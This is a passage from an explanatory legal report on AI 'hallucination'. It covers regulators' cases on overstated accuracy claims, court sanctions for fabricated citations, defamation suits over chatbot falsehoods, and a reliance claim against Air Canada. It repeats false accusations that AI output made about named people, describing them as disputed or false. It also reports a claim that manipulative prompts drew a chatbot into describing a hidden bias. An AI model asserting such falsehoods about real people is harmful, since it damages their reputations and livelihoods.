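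The case against Workado is closer to the dispute over hallucination rates. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Commission alleged that the company had developed the underlying model for academic writing and that its accuracy on general text was only 53%, little better than a coin toss. Workado settled without a payment. The order, which became final in August 2025, requires it to have and keep reliable evidence for any accuracy claim. Workado had presented a high score on one kind of text as its accuracy on all kinds, and a company could do the same with a hallucination rate measured on short, simple documents.

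In 2026 the Commission turned to the leading developers. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Commission was investigating possible consumer protection violations and had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. These are demands for information, not charges, and the reported subjects do not include hallucination rates. But they show that the Commission is willing to use its ordinary powers over unfair and deceptive practices against the companies that build the models, not only against small firms that sell products based on them.

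In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against DeepSeek over whether it warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could hallucinate. The authority used the word for output containing inaccurate, misleading or invented information, which is almost as broad as the Texas definition. It closed the case around the end of the year, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer warnings, without deciding whether the earlier warnings had broken the law.

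The Italian case concerned a warning DeepSeek had left out, while the Texas case concerned a claim Pieces had advertised. A company can comply with an order like the Italian one without measuring anything, since the warning is true of every chatbot. The warning may also be of little use to customers, because it does not identify which answers to check, and someone new to the word "hallucinations" may not know that it includes an outdated refund policy. Thomson Reuters uses plainer language in the notice for its Westlaw tool, warning that the tool "can occasionally produce inaccuracies" and telling lawyers to do further research. Whether such notices protect a company when a customer sues depends on private law.

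### Whether the word protects a seller or exposes it

The word "hallucination" protects a seller when it makes a narrow promise sound broad. A lawyer may read "hallucination-free citations" as a promise that the answers are reliable, while the company can say it promised only that the links open real cases. To challenge the slogan, a regulator would have to show how lawyers understood it, and the company could reply that lawyers know they must read their sources. Pieces's "severe hallucination" rate gave the company further protection, because a buyer had to know what both "hallucination" and "severe" meant.

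Undefined wording is also risky. Magesh and colleagues warn that sellers who don't specify which mistakes their tools avoid could face claims for false advertising or unfair competition, including from rivals under the federal Lanham Act. Rivals have the money and expertise to run tests that most customers can't. LexisNexis' use of the Stanford results against Thomson Reuters suggests that rivals would also have the motive.

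Sellers take a greater risk when they publish a number than when they use a slogan, because somebody can check the number. If Pieces had only called its software "highly accurate", Texas would have had much less to investigate. But if regulators pursue only companies that publish rates, sellers will learn to use adjectives instead, and hospitals will know even less about what they are buying. The DoNotPay case is somewhat reassuring, since the Commission demanded evidence for "robot lawyer" even though the phrase contains no number.

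The Texas agreement also reduces the problem by letting Pieces keep advertising rates if it explains them. But it binds only Pieces. Other sellers can treat it as a sign of what the state expects, or decide it is safer not to advertise rates.

Readers can check any of these claims by replacing "hallucination" with "error", the word Dahn prefers. The LexisNexis slogan then becomes "100% error-free linked legal citations", and a citation to the wrong judge's opinion would plainly break that promise. Few sellers would want to make such a promise, and Dahn wrote that it would be "quite some time" before answers were completely free of errors.

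## False citations in court filings

A lawyer who files a false citation from an AI tool is personally responsible for it, regardless of what the tool's seller promised. Courts require whoever files a document to check it, so they rarely need to know what caused the error, and the company that built the tool is not a party to the case.

### The duty to check

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The penalty was $5,000. Under a federal rule, a lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that its arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" Castel wrote. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith,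 based on their "conscious avoidance" and their misleading statements to the court (quoted in Vaquill, a legal data company, 2026).

Courts have not accepted ignorance of the technology as an excuse. In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025), a lawyer said he had not known that AI could invent legal authority. The judges accepted his explanation but still ordered him to pay $10,000. According to NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026), a federal court in Tacoma rejected a similar excuse in July 2026 from a lawyer who had filed dozens of inaccurate citations.

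The duty also covers people without lawyers. In *JML Rose Pty Ltd v Jorgensen (No 3)*, a Federal Court of Australia judgment, Wheatley (2025) held that a bankrupt man who represented himself had to verify his citations like everyone else. She pointed out that some legal research websites are free and that the Queensland Supreme Court library is open to the public.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, explains the rule most fully in its order in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). Lawyers for three asylum seekers had filed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". Unlicensed law graduates had written the legal arguments, and no lawyer at the firm had read the cases they cited. Mike Sethi, who signed the brief, and William Rounds, who argued the case, told the judges that the firm banned AI and that they had not suspected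 anyone of using it.

The judges considered the ban irrelevant. A lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", whatever happened during drafting. A false citation is just as much a breach if a person made it up without a computer.

In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court applied the duty without finding out whether AI was involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a lawyer had cited two fictitious cases, could not explain them, and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court struck out the citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. A commercial tracker of AI failures listed the case as an AI incident, although its own rule requires a court to have established where the false citations came from. People now seem to assume that a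 fake citation came from AI, even without proof.

### One check for many faults

The vagueness of "hallucination" does less harm to a lawyer checking a brief than to an engineer repairing a chatbot. The shop in the refund example had to find out which of six faults produced the wrong date, because the faults needed different repairs. A lawyer can catch most faults in a legal citation by opening the source, reading it and making sure it is current, whether the tool guessed, misread a real opinion or merged two cases into one.

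One drawback of the rule is that court rulings include little information about the tools. By Vaquill's count, a public database of such decisions had 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026, and 466 of them did not identify the tool. A developer could not use these records to work out how often its product fails or which type of failure is most common.

The sanction falls on the lawyer even when the AI tool is known. In *Farris*, an April 2026 ruling from the federal appeals court for several Midwestern states and Tennessee, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product for lawyers. The court warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". In 2024, an Australian lawyer relied on an AI research module built into his office software. The judge referred him to the state regulator, which later barred him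 from running his own practice and put him under supervision for two years. Sanctions rulings do not decide whether a lawyer in that position could recover the loss from the software company.

The cause of an error does matter when a lawyer lies about it. In *LNU*, Rounds noticed the two invented cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to correct them as "typographical errors" and offered two real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Apart from one uncontroversial legal standard in *Udo*, neither case supported the points he had cited it for. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, but conceded minutes later that it was "possible".

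The Ninth Circuit fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. For two years, their firm must state in every filing, under penalty of perjury, whether AI was used and that the signing lawyer has checked the citations. The judges wrote that the penalties were severe because of the repeated dishonesty, and that prompt disclosure and an apology might have led to lighter ones. They now expect a lawyer who discovers a false citation to tell the court where it came from.

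### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the database that Vaquill counted. An earlier copy listed 1,312 cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom alone by late October.

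Charlotin's 2,334 entries are mostly decisions in which the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Many ended in a warning. Of the 1,492 US entries in October, 885 involved people representing themselves. Among the 587 involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with an order to pay money. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, although some of these figures include the other side's legal fees.

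The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not think there are many cases "all things considered".

The latest figures will probably rise. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 listed for the fourth quarter, so Charlotin was apparently still adding older decisions. At the pace of its first eight weeks, the quarter would end with about 200 cases, still a large drop. But the database can include only errors that somebody noticed, and some kinds are much harder to notice than others.

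### Invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed cases

Charlotin labels the errors in most entries as fabrications, false quotations or misrepresentations, but does not publish a total for each label. One filing can have all three. In *Iovino v. Michael Stapleton Associates*, he records two fabricated cases, two false quotations and one misrepresented case.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
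|---|---|---|
| Invented case | "Eduardo v. Garland", in *LNU* | Searching for the case and finding nothing |
| False quotation | 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief in *Noland* | Searching the cited opinion for the quoted words |
| Misdescribed case | *Singh v. Gonzales*, cited in *LNU* as a ruling on translation errors, though it was about a late request to reopen a case | Reading the opinion and comparing it with the claim |

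Software can do the searches in the first two rows almost instantly. In *Noland*, the brief quoted a real opinion as condemning "frivolous litigation tactics", but the judges noted that the words "frivolous" and "tactics" appear nowhere in it. The check in the third row takes legal judgement. The Ninth Circuit observed that some misdescriptions are obvious because the opinion never mentions the topic, while others are hard to tell apart from poor legal reasoning.

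The errors people noticed in *LNU* fit this order. Rounds found the invented cases himself. His firm's correction did not mention two false quotations in the same brief, and the judges found the misdescribed cases in a later one. The opposing government lawyers had not pointed out the invented cases in their reply.

The Ninth Circuit's order contains an error of the third kind. It cites a real study, the tests of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, but swaps two of the results, giving the hallucination rate as 17% for Westlaw and 33% for Lexis. It also calls the test questions representative, although the researchers deliberately made them hard. A program that checks whether citations exist would not catch either mistake. There is no sign that AI was involved, which tends to support the judges' view that people need the same checks as AI.

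A court can accept even an invented case if nobody searches for it. Reason's *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer* describes a family dispute in which the trial judge relied on one of the fictitious cases in the father's brief, even though the mother's lawyer had promptly warned the judge about them.

The difference also affects how to read the falling totals. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, courts will catch fewer errors even if the number of misdescribed cases stays the same. The Ninth Circuit believed newer models follow this pattern, but its evidence was the 2024 data from Magesh and colleagues. Nobody has measured how many misdescribed cases get past the courts.

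Some entries fit none of the three labels. In one, an expert witness in New York had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculation of damages and could not remember what he had asked it. The judge tried the calculation on Copilot and got different results. The case appears in a list of hallucination cases, although the complaint was that nobody could verify the calculation.

### Whether penalties follow the type of error

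The six cases below suggest that the type of error has little effect on the penalty.

| Case | What was false | What the lawyer did next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | Invented cases | Made misleading statements | $5,000 |
| *Thomas v. Commissioner* (2024) | Three misdescribed cases | Admitted not reviewing a paralegal's work | Document struck out, no fine |
| *Noland* (2025) | Mostly false quotations, with misdescribed cases and a few invented ones | Admitted fault and apologised | $10,000 |
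| San Jose employment case (2026) | One allegedly invented case | Corrected it promptly | No sanction for the citation |
| *LNU* (2026) | All three types | Blamed typing errors and denied using AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension |
| *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026) | False quotations and misdescribed cases | Removed the quotation marks | $2,500 |

The lawyer's response seems to matter more. Law360's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) reports that the judge in the San Jose case refused to impose a sanction because the lawyer had promptly corrected the brief and taken steps to prevent a repeat. But the lawyer in *Noland* apologized and still paid the largest fine in the table. The judges there started from the cost of processing a frivolous appeal and called $10,000 "conservative". The law firm Steptoe describes a harsher outcome in a Mississippi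 fee dispute in which both sides cited invented cases. The judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district for two years.

Courts disagree about whether a lawyer whose citations are wrong should be treated more leniently for stating the law correctly. In *Thomas*, the US Tax Court gave this as one reason for leniency, along with the client's limited means. The Ninth Circuit rejected the same argument, because a lawyer who knows of a case that supports the point has a duty to cite it.

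The type of error affects what a court must establish before it can punish anyone. An invented case is never legal authority, but a real case can have several reasonable interpretations, and lawyers are supposed to argue for the one that helps their client. The Ninth Circuit therefore limited its discipline to "gross misrepresentations", such as citing *Singh* on a subject it does not discuss. A judge who notices a subtler misdescription is less likely to penalize it.

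Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes *Leiske*, in which a lawyer used AI to help draft and condense the arguments in a brief to a Delaware court. When the other side reported false quotations and invented legal rules, the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, filed a corrected version. It removed the quotation marks but kept the more serious error, the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The judge spared the firm because it had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

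An Oregon court had already called a similar correction a cover-up in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Somebody had deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law they were supposed to support. These corrections are the closest the court cases come to supporting the claim that a single label leads people to make the wrong fix. A lawyer who thinks of a hallucination as a fake quotation may believe that removing the quotation marks solves the problem. But a wish to avoid embarrassment or extra work would explain both corrections just as well.

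### The judges' disagreement over the word

In *JML Rose*, Leigh Jorgensen was trying to have his bankruptcy annulled and admitted using AI to prepare his arguments. Wheatley dismissed the application because he had not met the legal test, and listed six problems with his submissions:

- cases that did not exist
- real cases that did not support the principle he cited them for
- quotations that did not exist
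- cases with little or no relevance
- a section of the Bankruptcy Act that parliament had repealed in 2016
- a court rule that did not exist

She then objected to calling such references hallucinations because she thought the term "seeks to legitimise the use of AI". She wrote that they were "simply fabricated, fictional, false, fake" and could therefore mislead. She did not explain how the term would legitimise AI use, but perhaps she meant that it makes a false citation sound like a harmless quirk of a useful tool.

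Her preferred words suit the invented cases, quotations and rule very well, but the rest of her list less well, because the repealed section was once good law and the irrelevant cases were real. The summary at the top of the judgment also refers to "hallucinated case references".

Less than a month later, the California Court of Appeal ended *Noland* by calling "hallucination" a "particularly apt" word. It reasoned that AI hallucinates law to a lawyer, who takes it as real and repeats it to a court. The judges worried about false statements that people circulate and believe until they become "fact" and "law" in some minds. For them, the word describes how convincing the output is to its reader. This describes what happened to the lawyer in *Noland* well, but it hardly fits lawyers who never read the brief.

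Both courts feared that false law would spread. Wheatley blacked out the false citations so that AI systems would not pick them up from her judgment, but the California judges printed an apparently invented case with its full reference. In *LNU*, the judges put the names of invented cases in quotation marks to distinguish them from real ones.

The Ninth Circuit kept the word "hallucination" and applied it to two kinds of error, "fabrications" and "inaccuracies". It rejected the definition used by some sellers of legal research tools, which covers only fabrications, and agreed with Magesh and colleagues that this definition was "plainly irrational". The court's approach is probably the most useful of the three for warning lawyers, because somebody who hears only about "fake" cases may stop checking once they find that the case exists.

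None of these word choices changed the outcome of a case. Jorgensen would have lost whatever the wording, and the rules the American lawyers broke do not contain the word "hallucination."

### How court guidance groups the errors

The same difference appears in courts' guidance. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges and their staff in England and Wales and in some UK-wide tribunals, defines hallucinations as "incorrect or misleading results that AI models generate". This definition is as broad as the one in the Texas settlement with Pieces and uses almost the same wording. The guidance lists several possible causes, including too little training data and the statistical nature of the models.

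For the Federal Court of Australia, Mortimer (2026), in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)*, set out what the court expects from everyone who files documents or gives evidence. Both texts list kinds of error, and three of them are nearly identical:

| Error | British guidance | Australian practice note |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious cases, quotations or other legal sources | A form of hallucination | Caused by hallucinations "or for any other reason" |
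| Incorrect or misleading information about the law | A form of hallucination | Listed separately |
| Factual errors | A form of hallucination | Listed separately |
| Confirming that information is accurate when it is not | Not listed | Listed separately |

The British text uses "hallucination" for the whole group, while in the Australian text it is only one possible cause of fictitious sources. The Australian wording would cover a case like *State v. Smith*, where nobody established how the citations arose. It also makes readers less likely to think that an answer without invented cases is free of error.

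The fourth item in the table matters because some people check a chatbot's answer by asking the chatbot whether it is true. One of the lawyers in *Mata* did this, and ChatGPT replied that an invented case was real. The British guidance instead tells judges to check legal material against maintained, authoritative sources. Its signs of AI use include unfamiliar citations, American spelling and persuasive text with obvious errors of substance. Most of those signs would not reveal a familiar British case that the writer had misdescribed.

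Mortimer's practice note requires the person responsible for a document prepared with AI to confirm that the legal authorities "exist and support the proposition stated". Jorgensen's invented cases would fail the first requirement, and his real but misdescribed cases would fail the second.

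## Defamation suits over false statements about people

When a chatbot falsely describes someone as a criminal, that person has usually not used the chatbot, accepted its terms or seen its warnings. They may learn of the false statement only when a customer cancels an order. Their main legal remedy is to sue the company behind the chatbot for defamation. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six such suits in the United States over two years.

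In the United States, a defamation claim usually requires a false statement of fact, its publication to someone else, fault and harm. A company that calls the output a hallucination more or less concedes that it was false. The word can still help the company's defence, because readers who know that chatbots hallucinate might not take the answer as fact, and because it suggests an accident that nobody at the company knew about.

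| Suit | False statement at issue | State of the suit |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, Minnesota | The state attorney general had sued a solar company | A federal judge sent it back to state court in January 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | Women had accused an activist of sexual assault, among other claims | The judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
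| *Keene v. Google*, Illinois | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | The judge let most of it proceed in September 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers ran subscription scams | The court granted an interim injunction in May 2026, and Google announced an appeal |

### Whether readers take the answer as fact

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters was not a party to the suit, and nobody had accused him of fraud or embezzlement, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains.

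*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the three independent grounds on which Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. This finding rested partly on warnings, because Riehl had agreed to terms that mentioned incorrect output and had seen several disclaimers. But he had also received "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT before, and in this exchange ChatGPT had told him that it could not provide the information he wanted. The ruling therefore gives much less protection to a company whose users see one line of small print and an answer that looks normal.

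James Keene's suit is closer to that situation. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, then earned a pardon by informing on a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, for the FBI. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. In 2025, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" allegedly got AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence, in one case for murdering three women. The Overviews cited a Wikipedia page that contained neither claim.

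Google argued that its Overviews carry a warning that they "may include mistakes", and that readers could easily check the linked page. Judge Thomas Durkin rejected both arguments at this stage, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed no warning, so the parties disagreed about whether it appeared. Durkin also reasoned that linking to an accurate page did not make up for the false summary, because a citation gives readers a reason to trust the summary without checking the page. He distinguished Walters's case because somebody who types a name into Google wants "factual information, not AI work product", whereas Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had seen many signs that it was wrong.

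Durkin's distinction seems right for now, but it may weaken. As more people learn that AI answers can contain hallucinations, companies can argue more plausibly that no reasonable reader believes those answers. A claimant's best reply would be evidence that actual readers believed the false statement.

### Who published the answer, and to whom

Section 230, a federal statute, has long given American search engines a strong defence on publication, because it does not treat them as the publishers of information that somebody else provided. If a search leads to a libellous blog post, the victim can sue the blogger but not Google. *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (2024) contrasts this with AI Overviews, whose text Google's own Gemini model generates. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss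 why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, arguing that he had not identified who received the statements. It did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed, for that motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Claimants have difficulty identifying recipients because a chatbot's answer appears on one user's screen and, unlike a newspaper article, leaves no public copy. The company may hold the only record of it.

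In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in the Delaware Superior Court, Starbuck mentioned his children, colleagues and two unnamed people who had asked him about the accusations. He also cited a figure from Google's AI, according to which 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google argued that he could not rely on this figure while claiming that the AI habitually produced falsehoods. Judge Meghan Adams answered that she could not assume the AI's output was always false. At this stage, Delaware requires only that a claim be "reasonably conceivable", a lower bar than the federal test that Keene's suit had to pass. Starbuck's lawyer conceded that the two unnamed people would eventually have to be named and questioned.

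### What a company knows about its own errors

Fault is the hardest element to prove. Suppose a company tests its chatbot and finds that 1% of its answers about people are false. The company can expect about 10,000 false answers in every million, but any particular answer, before anyone reads it, is 99% likely to be true. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the disputed statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Knowing that some answers will be wrong does not obviously meet that test.

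Walters argued that OpenAI had acted with actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that ChatGPT's answer to Riehl would probably be false. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, says she rejected the idea that a model's maker is automatically liable for every hallucination, and implied that taking steps against hallucination rules out actual malice altogether.

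The second point seems too generous. A company can work hard to reduce errors overall and still ignore one that somebody has reported. An average error rate can also hide kinds of question on which most answers are false, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If a company's own tests showed that its model nearly always invented the contents of documents it could not open, the company would have known that its summary of such a document was probably false. A claimant would need test results for that type of failure to make this argument, which gives companies a reason not to run the tests.

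A private individual usually has to prove only negligence, a standard that fits these systems better because the company's general knowledge of the risk counts directly. Cason found no negligence by OpenAI either. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, credits this finding to the company's industry-leading work on hallucinations and its efforts to warn users. Goldman's blog points out that comparing a company with an industry standard raises expensive questions, such as what the standard is and whether the company should have adopted a better one.

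Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, could provide a better test of negligence. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state attorney general had sued it over its sales practices, and cited sources that contained no such claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company is apparently not a public figure and has evidence of lost sales. So far the courts have decided only where to hear the case. Google had 30 days to move it to federal court once it could tell that more than $75,000 was at stake. A letter of 14 March 2025 put the company's losses at $24.7 million, but Google waited until June, so Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to state court.

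### What changes after a complaint

A company may know only that its AI makes errors in general until someone complains about a specific false statement. Keene says he complained to Google three times in 2025 and that it apologised each time for an error by its AI. An apology that blames the software is evidence that the company knew the statement was false, even though it may seem to distance the company from the error.

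Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the new complaint that Keene filed on 14 October. The complaint lists an Overview from 15 June 2026 that described him as serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. He had complained a year earlier about an Overview that contained the same claim. If he can prove this, it is good evidence of recklessness, although he would still have to show that somebody responsible knew about the claim and could have stopped it.

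Keene's newer examples help his case less. Overviews from July and September 2026 allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin, but he had complained to Google about an invented life sentence, which gave it little warning that Overviews would exaggerate his real conviction. Durkin had already declined to let the suit proceed on a 2025 Overview that said only that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking".

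Starbuck's warnings go back further, to December 2023, when he complained publicly about Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 statements he is suing over all came after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October.

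Nobody has shown the court what those letters said. Adams let the case proceed because they might have listed the same falsehoods and reached the people who could correct them. At trial, Starbuck will have to show that particular people at Google who were responsible for the statements acted with actual malice. This rule developed for publishers, where a reporter or editor approves the words, but no employee approves a chatbot's answer. Adams did not decide whether the responsible people are engineers, the legal department or a larger team.

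Her refusal to dismiss the case is weak evidence of who will win, because Walters also survived a motion to dismiss and then lost after the parties had gathered evidence.

### A chatbot's account of its own design

As a second argument for actual malice, Starbuck alleges that Google's AI told him it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically. If it did have that bias, somebody at Google intended the false statements. Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced the answer.

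Adams said that for the theory to work, the AI would have to be able to examine its own programming, learn from it that Google had built it to defame people like Starbuck, and report this accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but would not dismiss it before either side had produced evidence. Calvert (2026) also highlights this "sensational" theory of actual malice in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

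The chatbot's answer is weak evidence. A model generates a description of its own design the same way it generates any other text, without checking what its developer intended. A question that assumes political bias may well prompt the model to say it is biased. Starbuck himself alleges that the system invented an ex-wife and a criminal record for him, so it could just as easily have invented a plot.

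The theory has some basis, because a model can sometimes repeat hidden instructions that its developer put in its input. But a jury would need a reason to believe this particular answer, such as a matching instruction in Google's files. In practice, the theory may mainly help Starbuck get access to those files.

### Proof of harm

Cason's third ground was that Walters had suffered no harm. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that Walters admitted this when OpenAI's lawyers questioned him. He also could not recover punitive damages, because Georgia law requires a claimant to ask for a correction first and he had not done so.

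Wolf River can point to particular customers, including one who cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 after reading about the supposed lawsuit, even though the chief executive had assured them it was false. The cancellation also supports the first element, because it makes it hard to argue that no reasonable reader would believe the answer. It does not prove the whole loss, which Wolf River later estimated at $110 million to $210 million.

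Other claimants allege harm that is harder to measure. Delaware law presumes harm from some kinds of accusation, but Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not. Adams found that Starbuck's account of emotional distress, including fear of a revenge attack on his family, was enough under either state's law. Keene's amended complaint gives a minimum of $2.5 million on its first page and what appears to be $250 million later, without explaining the difference.

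### The German rulings

The Munich case began with searches for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". In January 2026, two AI Overviews answered "Yes", adding that the publisher was known for dubious practices or that there were signs of them. The Overviews described subscription traps and unexpected bills. The publisher and its subsidiary said these details were about unconnected firms.

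Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to the email address they had used and directed them to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced similar text. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I (2026) prohibited Google from repeating eight of the claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. The court held that the Overviews were Google's own content rather than search results, so the EU's Digital Services Act did not protect Google as a host of other people's material. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarises the court's reasons: the Overviews have their own wording, some of their claims appear in no source, and victims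 would otherwise have no legal remedy.

Google argued, as it did against Keene, that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the sources. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that the Munich court also rejected this argument, because the cited sources did not support the claims. According to Security Management, the court denied the Overviews the free-speech protection given to a person's opinions because an algorithm produces them. Treating the text as Google's own for liability but not for free-speech protection is consistent, because a company can be responsible for what its product generates even if the text expresses nobody's opinion.

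The publishers did not have to prove that the defendant was careless or knew the statement was false, because they asked for an order to stop, which German law grants without such proof. A claim for damages would normally require fault. The ruling therefore makes it much easier to get a falsehood removed but does not settle who pays for the lost business. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual.

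Google said that the decision was not final and that it would appeal, but the injunction took effect immediately. By late October, Forrester had counted two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. Regional court rulings do not bind other German courts, so another court could still disagree.

### How the type of failure affects the case

When an answer merges two people or firms, a clear complaint shows the company exactly what to fix, so a company that kept merging them afterwards would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the error. Google's later Overviews in the Munich case show that the system could keep the firms apart. In a similar claim under way in Ontario, the musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges that an Overview confused him with a man of the same surname and described him as a convicted sex offender, according to TechHelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google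 liable for false AI claims*. He learned of it after a First Nation cancelled his concert. The life sentence in Keene's Overviews may have come from a similar confusion with Hall, though Durkin did not need to decide that.

Invented accusations are harder to anticipate because they can change every time. Google's AI allegedly produced claims that Starbuck had been accused of assault, then that he had been convicted in 2001, then that he had shot a man in the leg. Google could not keep up by blocking each claim after a complaint. Stopping the system from linking a named person to a crime without a supporting source would be more effective. Starbuck could argue that Google knew its AI was producing false criminal accusations against him, even if it could not predict the next one. It remains open whether that counts as knowing that a particular new claim is false. His argument is simpler for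 the claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, because that claim appears four times among the 22 statements.

When a real source doesn't support the answer, as Keene and Wolf River allege, the company could have found the error before anybody complained by comparing the answer with the page. The comparison has to be careful, though. One newspaper article that Google cited mentioned Wolf River, but not as a defendant, so software that only looked for Wolf River's name would have passed the answer.

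Checking an AI Overview against its source would not catch an error in the source itself. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that a builder has a fraud conviction, and an Overview repeats the report accurately. Google responded publicly to the Munich ruling by saying that Overviews are "designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". That would be a reasonable defence here, though not for claims that appear in no source. The Munich court's point about unsupported claims would not apply, but its point that Google uses its own words still would. In the United States, relying on a reputable newspaper usually counts against a finding of recklessness, so a public figure would probably have to show that Google kept repeating the report after learning it was wrong.

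## Liability for wrong answers that users relied on

Unlike most people defamed by AI output, someone who loses money by believing a chatbot has usually chosen to use it, and may have accepted its terms and seen its warnings. They can argue that the company running the chatbot misled them, that the provider was careless, or that the software was a defective product. A Canadian tribunal has upheld a claim for misleading information, and a Chinese court has rejected a claim based on carelessness. The European Union is about to extend strict liability for defective products to software, but it will not cover purely financial losses.

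### An airline's wrong answer about fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,640.36 for flights to Toronto and back and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused it.

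*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treats a wrong answer that a customer relied on as negligent misrepresentation. Besides the usual elements of negligence, Moffatt had to show that the airline's statement was untrue or misleading and that relying on it was reasonable. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found for Moffatt on every point.

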